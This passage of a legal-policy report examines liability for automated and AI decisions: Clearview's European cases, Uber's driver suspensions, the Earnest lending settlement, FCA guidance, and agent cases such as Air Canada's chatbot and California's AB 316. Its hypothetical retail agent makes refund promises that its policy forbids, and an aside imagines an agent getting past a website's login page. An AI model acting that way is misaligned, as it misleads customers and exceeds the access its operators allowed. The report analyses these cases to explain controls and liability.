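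Serving the papers would not get the fine paid, because no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fines. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned that such fines may be unenforceable abroad. The Greek authority knew this when it imposed the maximum fine. "We don't expect to get the payment," one official told Solomon, describing a strategy of naming and shaming.

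Clearview argues that the law doesn't apply to it. Its chief legal officer said in 2024 that it had no place of business or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said of deleting French faces that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. If he is right, Clearview can't comply with any country's deletion order without deleting everything and starting again.

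Campaigners and regulators have started to look at the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could expose executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The threat of prison may deter executives who want to travel to Austria more than a €20 million fine deters a company that doesn't intend to pay it.

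### The British appeals

Britain is where Clearview has chosen to fight, and the case has turned on whether the regulator had any power over the company at all. A foreign company with no British establishment comes under the UK GDPR if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. (Selling to people there is the other route, but nobody relies on it here.)

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, fined Clearview AI and issued an enforcement notice against it in May 2022. On 17 October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, overturned both. According to IAPP's *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI*, the judges thought that Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, but that its processing was related to monitoring by its clients. That would have brought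 the processing under British law if the clients had been ordinary businesses. Because they were foreign police forces and government agencies, the tribunal held that the law did not cover it.

The ICO appealed, and in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) the Upper Tribunal accepted three of its four grounds. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in Britain and that working for foreign governments did not exempt the company. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must now treat the ICO as having had jurisdiction and decide whether the fine was justified. But in December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

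The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court, though he had to rely on a written argument from Privacy International, which supports the ICO. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain. If it doesn't, the second is whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. If it does, the third is whether the processing is exempt because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International says that a yes to the first question ends the appeal. It also says that only governments can claim the immunity given to governments, and that Clearview doesn't claim it for its own activities.

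The second question matters most to other suppliers. If the court answers yes, a foreign company that holds data on people in Britain can fall under British law because of how its customers use its product, even if it never monitors anyone itself. Suppliers usually argue that they aren't responsible for what customers do with their products. The rule would cover only suppliers that process such data and whose customers use the product to monitor people, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model for writing emails is unlikely to be affected.

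Even if the ICO won completely, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide the merits of the fine, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. Britain would then face the same problem as Greece and Italy, which have been unable to collect their fines, unless Clearview, having taken part in the proceedings, decided to pay.

### Warning off the customers

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said, "Clearview breaks the law, and this makes using the services ..." as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. He added that Dutch organisations using the service could expect heavy fines. His reasoning goes further than the Swedish court's, which concerned how the police had used the app. On Wolfsen's view, a buyer breaks the law by using a product whose maker obtained the data illegally,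 so a careful buyer would have to ask where its supplier's data came from.

The European market seems to have closed to Clearview, but it is harder to say how much regulators' pressure on customers contributed. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that its tool could apparently be reached from there only through a connection that disguises the user's location. The Swedish police stopped using the tool on 3 March 2020, eleven months before IMY fined them, after newspapers had reported the story and the force's own data protection officer had stepped in. Clearview also has a legal motive for staying out of Europe, since its defence rests mainly on having no business there.

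As far as anyone can tell, the faces are still in Clearview's database. A European boycott puts little pressure on the company because its main business is American, with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among its top clients. Once the last European customer has gone, European regulators have no one left to act against, and the boycott has helped the people in the photographs only if their own police were searching for them.

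### Uber's suspended drivers

A company with an office in Europe is in a different position. For example, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for letting software suspend drivers. It was the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta.

The case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to the French authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and under the GDPR the authority where a company has its main establishment leads the investigation for the whole EU. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to two Dutch fines on Uber, €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In total, the complaint has led to about €1.1 billion in fines.

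Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare or drivers accepting trips they did not mean to complete, and suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low and, according to the authority, removed some of them permanently. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions. Because suspended drivers can't earn anything through Uber, even temporary suspensions had a serious enough effect to fall under Article 22. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, which was a separate breach.

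Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, which may have affected many more people. The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the effect on its drivers. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher, and the authority calculated this one as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Clearview, a much smaller company, received the €20 million maximum in Greece.

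Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and the fine came more than three years after the last of them. The drivers receive none of the money, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

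Uber wrote the software itself, so there was no supplier to share the blame. Hennis (2026), who writes for a firm that sells compliance training, argues in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that buying the software would not have helped. Hennis points out that a contract can make the supplier responsible for documentation, testing and retraining, but it can't move the human review of a driver's case to the supplier. The reviewer must have the authority and time to overrule the software, and access to the reasons it flagged the driver.

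A deployer depends on its supplier for the information its reviewers need. It can hire reviewers and give them authority, but the reviewers have nothing to review if the product shows only a score. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised concerns about this kind of dependence in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to spot the risks, and that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible.

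The Clearview cases suggest that more than one party will often be responsible. The Swedish police could easily have prevented their own breach by blocking the app or clearly telling staff not to use it, so fining them seems fair. But only Clearview could have stopped collecting the photographs, and European law had already made it responsible for that collection.

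## Regulators of lending, hiring and health cover

Banks, employers and health insurers answer to data protection authorities like other companies, but they also have their own regulators and laws. Most of those laws are older than the AI systems they now cover. Since 1976, US lenders have had to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model must still give reasons, whether it built the model or bought it.

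### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. It also requires an adverse action notice, a written statement of specific reasons, when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Congress intended the notices to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they have to explain their decisions, and to help applicants deal with the reason or point out a mistake.

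Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons in these notices. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually scored, even if they seem odd. If a model lowers applicants' scores for driving an old car, the notice must list "age of automobile", though the lender need not explain why a car's age matters.

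This is easy with a simple scorecard. Suppose a lender awards points for three things and lends to anyone with at least 200.

| What the lender scores | Points available | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of repaying past loans | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Debts compared with income | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 180 | 70 |

The applicant is 20 points short, and her debts are clearly the main reason.

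A machine learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the others, so a lender cannot simply list the points an applicant lost for each one. Lenders can run a second program that estimates the reasons for a rejection, for instance by changing one input at a time and measuring the effect on the score. But suppose the model heavily penalizes people who have recently changed jobs or moved house, with no extra penalty for doing both. If an applicant has done both, changing either input alone leaves her score the same, because the other still triggers the penalty. The program therefore reports neither as a reason and instead names a third factor, such as her number of credit cards, that lowered her score by only a few points. She cancels a card, applies again and is rejected again. Methods that change several inputs together would catch this case, but they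 are still approximations.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, addressed models whose decisions are hard to explain in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders may use estimated explanations but must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons for its credit decisions. The CFPB added that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.

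Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not tick the nearest reason when none of those listed fits. The law firm BH Law PLLC gives one of the CFPB's examples in *CFPB Circular 2023-03*. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably too vague a reason.

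The duty to give reasons falls on the lender, and the 2022 circular does not mention suppliers. A lender still has good reason to ask, before buying a model, whether the product can identify the factors that counted most against each applicant and whether the lender can verify the answer. If the seller refuses to say because its method is a trade secret, the lender cannot lawfully use the product for credit decisions.

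The CFPB withdrew the 2022 and 2023 circulars on 12 May 2025 (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The agency is still reviewing the documents and may reinstate some of them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The withdrawal left the Act and the notice rules in Regulation B in force, because the circulars were policy statements that advised enforcers how to read the law. But lenders no longer have a current federal statement that complexity does not excuse noncompliance, and they may reasonably guess that the CFPB will not look very hard for violations.

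### Earnest's student loans

On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The terms are in her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in court in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations, and no judge has ruled on them.

Earnest made new student loans and refinanced old ones. An application went through up to three stages. "Knockout rules" in the early stages rejected anyone who missed certain requirements, and a model then produced a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The refinancing model began as a scorecard much like the one above. Earnest's staff had chosen its inputs and weights based on what they thought would predict default.

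One input was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's borrowers default. Two applicants with identical incomes and debts could therefore get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. Campbell's office alleged that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than White applicants.

The office alleged disparate impact, not intentional discrimination by race. Under that theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others and has no legitimate business justification. A lender can test for this by running its model with and without the suspect input. Suppose the model approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants with the default rate included, and 59% and 54% without it. Removing the input narrows the gap from 15 percentage points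 to 5. If the model predicts defaults almost as well without it, the lender will have trouble justifying its use.

Those numbers are invented, because the settlement contains no approval rates by race and the size of the effect at Earnest is unknown. The settlement also doesn't establish how well the default rate predicted who would repay. Campbell's office said only that Earnest had chosen its inputs arbitrarily, with no firm procedure for checking whether they were predictive. Earnest could have answered that a college's default rate is at least relevant to whether its students repay.

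Earnest stopped using the default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. But the office alleged that the company designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. A model built that way can keep a bias even after the lender removes the input that caused it.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay. The office alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

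Earnest's staff were part of the problem too. Until 2018 its underwriters could in practice override the model, with a five-page appendix of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a better rate to somebody with a job at a top law firm. Staff discussed their own biases in internal messages. European data protection law relies on human review as a safeguard against automated decisions, but the office said the human decisions at Earnest were arbitrary as well.

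Earnest's adverse action notices failed because employees could not always select or identify the real reasons for a rejection. When employees rejected an application by hand, they chose reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, so employees picked other reasons. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, the application went to an employee who did not know either why the scoring model had rejected it.

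Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. Its policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general can decide whether any of it goes to borrowers. The other terms will probably cost Earnest more effort. It must:

- test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
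- keep an inventory of its lending models, with the algorithms and data used to train them, their parameters and their test results
- use interpretable models for lending, and have a way to check every reason on every notice
- stop using the default rate, the college's rank and the green-card rule
- report to the attorney general, at first on its own review and then every year for three years

Earnest built these models itself, so there was no supplier to pursue. The most troublesome input came from the Department of Education, which had done nothing wrong by publishing an average. The settlement covers models that Earnest uses as well as those it develops, which would matter if it started buying them. Earnest could not then complete its inventory unless the seller disclosed the model's training algorithm and data. A specialist credit-scoring company might agree to that under a confidentiality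 clause, but the developer of a large general-purpose model almost certainly would not. Earnest may hire an outside firm to review its compliance, but it remains fully responsible for the result.

### The CFPB's new rule on discrimination

Massachusetts based part of its case on federal lending law, and the CFPB has since changed its reading of that law. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, the agency states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. These changes do not affect the notice rules.

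The CFPB bases its argument on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which has no wording about effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some discrimination laws, but it looks at each law separately and gives weight to such wording. It has never ruled on this Act. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional committee reports, which are fairly clear on the point. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

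The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the more recent one on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

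The earlier lawsuit, from May, has more unusual plaintiffs. Two are companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). BLDS does statistical analysis for banks and other clients, and SolasAI develops software. Lenders' duty to look for disparate impact had given some suppliers a reason to sell fairness testing, and presumably both companies expect to lose business if that duty ends.

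### Hiring

Disparate impact came to lending from employment law, where *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) established it. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests it had bought for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than White workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The workers sued the company, not the publishers of the tests, and the Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if it had not intended to discriminate.

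An employer that screens applicants with AI is in much the same position. It can count how many men and women, or Black and White applicants, its software rejects. If the rates are far apart, it has to show that the software measures something the job requires, which usually requires evidence from the supplier about what the model measures and how well its scores predict performance. An employer that buys without asking for this evidence may have to defend a test it can't explain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company that sells hiring software, rejected applicants raised the question of whether the supplier is liable too.

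The CFPB's rule does not apply to hiring. Because the Supreme Court has read disparate impact into Title VII, a federal agency can't remove it by regulation. But agencies can stop bringing disparate-impact cases, and in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allows. Applicants can still sue and states can still act, but applicants who are rejected automatically seldom know that software was involved or how it treated other applicants.

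### Health cover

Health insurers normally don't pay for treatment they decide isn't medically necessary. California and Texas have limited the use of AI in these decisions and require meaningful human oversight of clinical decisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026). Lending law lets lenders automate decisions as long as they give reasons, but these health laws require a person to take part, perhaps because a patient wrongly refused treatment may not have time to correct the mistake and apply again.

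These limits apply to whoever makes the decision, so an insurer that buys a tool for reviewing claims needs one that shows a doctor the relevant records and lets the doctor disagree with it. The insurer can require both features in the contract, but only the insurer can give the doctor enough time to read the file.

Federal prosecutors can also use the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false claims for government money. Morgan Lewis notes that the Justice Department has signalled it may use the Act where AI plays a part in healthcare reimbursement. If software adds diagnoses that patients don't have and a hospital bills the government for them, the hospital has submitted false claims. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim, so a supplier that knew its product inflated bills could be liable, though a merely careless one probably would not be.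 Texas has pursued one supplier of hospital AI, Pieces Technologies, under the state's consumer protection law.

### Supervision without a fine

Massachusetts acted after Earnest had been lending for years. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, can step in earlier because firms need its permission to operate and must answer its questions. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew them from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out systems with the regulator's support.

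The examples create no new rules. They are meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI, according to a Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Among other things, those rules require firms to aim for good outcomes for their retail customers, and they hold named senior managers accountable for their areas. A firm that outsources an important function remains responsible for it. The consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, took the paper to mean that using AI does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

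The FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems, broadly those that matter most to the firm or its customers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

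A bank that takes the warning seriously would want advance notice when its supplier plans to change a model, so that it can test the new version, and a way to keep operating if the supplier withdrew the product. On its own, it can't deal with the risk that many other banks depend on the same model. A supervisor that sees all the banks can at least notice this, and under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and so bring it under direct oversight. The power is aimed at failures that would threaten that system, so the supplier of a model that gives slightly bad advice at thirty banks might not qualify.

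The FCA has also begun to address suppliers directly. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms that develop or use AI agents. The FCA's usual sanctions, such as restricting a firm's permission, work on firms that need that permission. For a technology company that doesn't need it, the expectations may be little more than advice, although its customers in the City have good reason to pass them on.

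Supervision of this kind can prevent harm before anybody complains, and a firm may be more candid with a regulator that isn't building a case against it. But its results are hard to see from outside, whereas Earnest's settlement showed other lenders exactly which inputs and missing tests had caused the trouble. The FCA's published examples of bad practice also don't compensate borrowers whose banks behave that way.

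### From federal agencies to the states

In the United States, federal regulators have pulled back from several of these areas since 2025. The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance and rewritten its discrimination rule, and the administration has tried to cut off its funding. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, the third judge to rule against it (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). After more than a year in court over its own budget, the CFPB is unlikely to start many difficult cases about algorithms.

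The FTC has become more lenient towards some suppliers. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and obtained an order. On 22 December 2025 the commissioners voted 2–0 to cancel it. According to the law firm Baker Botts, they reasoned that the complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used the tool to deceive people, not that Rytr had deceived anyone itself. The same day, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about fake reviews. So a company that posts fake reviews still risks enforcement, while the maker of a tool with honest uses has a better defence than before. That defence is not complete, as the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic ten months later showed.

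State attorneys general have filled part of the gap. They have broad consumer protection laws, which Campbell's office said in April 2024 apply to AI. Morgan Lewis points out that these laws often allow a penalty for each violation, don't require proof that any individual lost money, and make cases hard to move to federal court. This gives a state considerable leverage over a company that makes the same mistake many times. If a state could claim $5,000 for each faulty adverse action notice, 1,000 notices would cost a lender $5 million, twice what Earnest paid.

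States are also passing laws specifically about AI. New York requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set an individual price, and Colorado has passed legislation on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and insurance. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for federal law to override state AI laws. Baker Botts advises companies to keep complying with state laws because they remain enforceable until courts decide otherwise.

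The firm also advises companies to demand contracts in which AI suppliers promise to comply with state law, give prompt notice of incidents and allow audits. It suspects that most contracts signed before the recent state laws contain none of these terms. A large bank can probably get them by asking, but a small lender offered a supplier's standard contract may only be able to choose whether to sign.

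It isn't clear how far states can go in policing discrimination in lending. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the default rate broke federal credit law and therefore state law. A lender facing the same claim now would argue that the CFPB's new rule has removed its federal basis. The state could reply that its consumer protection law forbids unfair lending regardless, and that a court need not accept the CFPB's reading of the federal law. In *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the law firm FBT Gibbons advises lenders to keep managing disparate impact risk and not to change their fair lending policies abruptly.

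One state's settlement can change what a company does everywhere. Earnest paid Massachusetts over its treatment of borrowers there, but it agreed not to use a college's rank or default rate in any current or future model. As worded, that commitment also benefits graduates of low-ranked colleges in other states.

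## Chatbots and agents built on another company's model

Earnest built its own lending models, so it could remove the college default rate from them. A company that rents a frontier model can't remove part of it in the same way, because the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The company renting the model, or its vendor, sends it requests over the internet.

Each time a customer types a message, the shop's software sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and any relevant documents, such as the returns policy. The model sends back a reply. An agent can also act, for example by changing a booking or paying a refund. Its software gives the model a list of permitted actions, and the model can respond with a request to use one, such as a $300 refund on a particular order. The model can't issue the refund itself, so ordinary software carries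 out the request or refuses it, following rules that the shop or its vendor has written.

### What the shop controls

The appliance chain from the coffee-machine example can set six things, either directly or through its vendor.

| Control | What the chain might do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model to accept only unopened goods within 60 days | Models usually follow instructions, but not always |
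| Data supplied | Give the model the current policy and the customer's order | The model can misstate a document it has in front of it |
| Permitted actions | Let the agent look up and refund orders, but not change prices | No effect on what the agent tells customers |
| Spending limits | Block automatic refunds above $100 | No effect on what the agent tells customers |
| Human approval | Have an employee check larger refunds | Takes time, and a busy employee may approve without reading |
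| Logs | Save every message and action, with the model version | Useless if nobody reads them |

The ICO has warned about the weakness in the second row. It accepts that giving a model relevant documents can make it more accurate, but cautions that hallucinations may still occur, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend several of the other controls, which include giving an agent only the access it needs, monitoring it closely, introducing it in stages and requiring a person to approve high-risk actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*.

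Permissions and spending limits mainly protect the chain's money. An agent that can't issue a refund can still promise one, and a customer may act on the promise before any employee sees it. To control what the agent says, the chain could have ordinary software answer questions about returns from the policy file, or it could hold any message that mentions a refund until a second program has checked it against the policy. Both options make the agent less flexible, and the chain probably wanted an agent for its flexibility.

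The chain has no say over how the developer trains the model, and it can't see the training data or correct a flaw at the source. The developer also decides when to release new versions and retire old ones. A vendor can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but if its software requests the latest version, the model can change overnight. The developer also sets its own safeguards, such as filters against dangerous requests. If a stricter filter starts blocking questions about carving knives, a kitchen shop can complain or switch models, but it usually can't turn the filter off.

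### An update nobody asked for

Suppose the chain replaces its chatbot with an agent that can refund up to $100 on its own and passes larger refunds to an employee. Under the policy in the system prompt, the chain takes back unopened goods for 60 days and opened goods only if they are faulty. The prompt also says, "Be flexible with unhappy customers." For six months the model interprets this as advice about tone. Then the developer releases a new version, the vendor's software switches to it automatically, and the new version interprets the sentence as permission to make exceptions to the policy.

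On day 40, a customer asks whether she can try her $300 coffee machine and still return it, adding that she has had a dreadful week. The agent says yes. She opens the box and dislikes the coffee, but the employee reviewing the refund denies it. The spending limit has worked, but the customer is left with an opened machine that she could have returned the day before.

The chain and its vendor could have prevented this in several ways. The vendor could have stayed on the old version until it had tested the new one. The chain could have left out the vague sentence about flexibility. Either company could have kept a few hundred test questions and rerun them after every update. Some of the questions would have had to be written as if by angry customers, because the system might have handled all the polite ones correctly.

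Someone could also have read transcripts. If the new version makes a wrong promise in 2% of conversations about returns, a random sample of *n* transcripts has a 1 − 0.98^*n* chance of including at least one. That is about 64% for 50 transcripts and 95% for 150. With 1,000 such conversations a week, the chain misleads about 20 customers before the first weekly review. Honouring every promise would cost it up to $6,000 if they all bought the same machine, and less if it could resell the returns.

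Only the developer could have retrained the new version or tested it for a general tendency to promise upset customers things that its instructions forbid. The developer could also have warned its own customers that the new version responded differently to instructions, or kept the old one available for longer. But the developer didn't know the chain's returns policy and had probably never seen the system prompt. The chain's contracts determine whether it can recover any money from the developer or the vendor, but they don't affect the customer's claim against the chain.

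### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a promise made by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights there and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

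Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

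The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own words. The argument would have failed even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms as well, but did not produce them. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

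The decision is weak support for a general rule. It doesn't bind any court, and Rivers ordered Air Canada only to pay Moffatt, not to fix the chatbot. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system it was, and Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision also doesn't identify the chatbot's supplier, if there was one.

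The reasoning still applies to the coffee machine. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a seller carelessly gave a customer wrong information, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. The chain's customer opened the box because of what the agent told her, so she can show reliance and loss. She would find it harder to prove carelessness if the chain had tested the agent thoroughly and the update had arrived without notice. Air Canada offered no such evidence, so Rivers didn't have to decide how much testing is enough. A tribunal might excuse the chain for the first few customers, but probably not for those who asked after the complaints began.

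### California's AB 316

California has since written the principle into its Civil Code. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, gives Air Canada as an example of a defendant that tried the argument the bill rules out. Committee staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers later answered most of this objection by adding a clause that lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether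 they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of anyone else involved.

The words "developed, modified, or used" cover all three companies in the coffee-machine case. The developer made the model, the vendor built the agent from it, and the chain used the agent. None of them can argue in a California court that the agent acted on its own. But the chain can argue that the developer changed the model without warning and should bear part of the blame. To prove that, it would need logs that record the model version and show that the wrong promises began on the day of the update. The law therefore gives deployers a reason to keep good records and to bring their suppliers into the case.

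Under AB 316, a customer still has to prove every element of her claim. The law also creates no fines or new testing duties. Because it refers to harm to "the plaintiff", it fits private lawsuits better than state suits on behalf of consumers, and courts may have to decide whether it applies to the state suits.

Federal officials have taken a similar position without a new statute. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is one commentator's reading of a speech, and the FTC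 has issued no such rule, but a company under investigation would be better off with the logs.

An agent's autonomy can still matter where the law requires intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. Suppose the chain's agent, looking for a spare part, gets past the login page of a manufacturer's website. The chain may not have intended that, and perhaps no one did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped for such cases, though he agrees that agents' actions aren't independent of the people who made them. This is less of a problem in consumer law, where deception doesn't require intent.

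### The British regulators

Four British regulators, the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom, deal with most of what agents do online and work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on how existing law applies to agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, had said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

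The joint statement is about personal AI agents, which work for a consumer, for example by shopping or making bookings. The chain's agent works for the shop, so the CMA's guidance of March 2026 is more useful to a business in its position. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, although the consumer law it explains is. Besides the testing, regular review and quick fixes already mentioned, a business following the guidance should consider whether customers know they are dealing with AI, if that might affect their decisions. If another company supplies the agent, the business should also consider whether it has checked that the supplier trained the agent to comply with consumer law.

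The chain would do badly on checking its supplier, because it didn't find out what the update had changed, and on review, because nobody was reading the transcripts. How seriously the CMA took the matter would probably depend on how fast the chain then acted, since the guidance stresses speed where an agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers. Deleting one sentence from the system prompt might be enough, but the chain would have to rerun its tests to find out.

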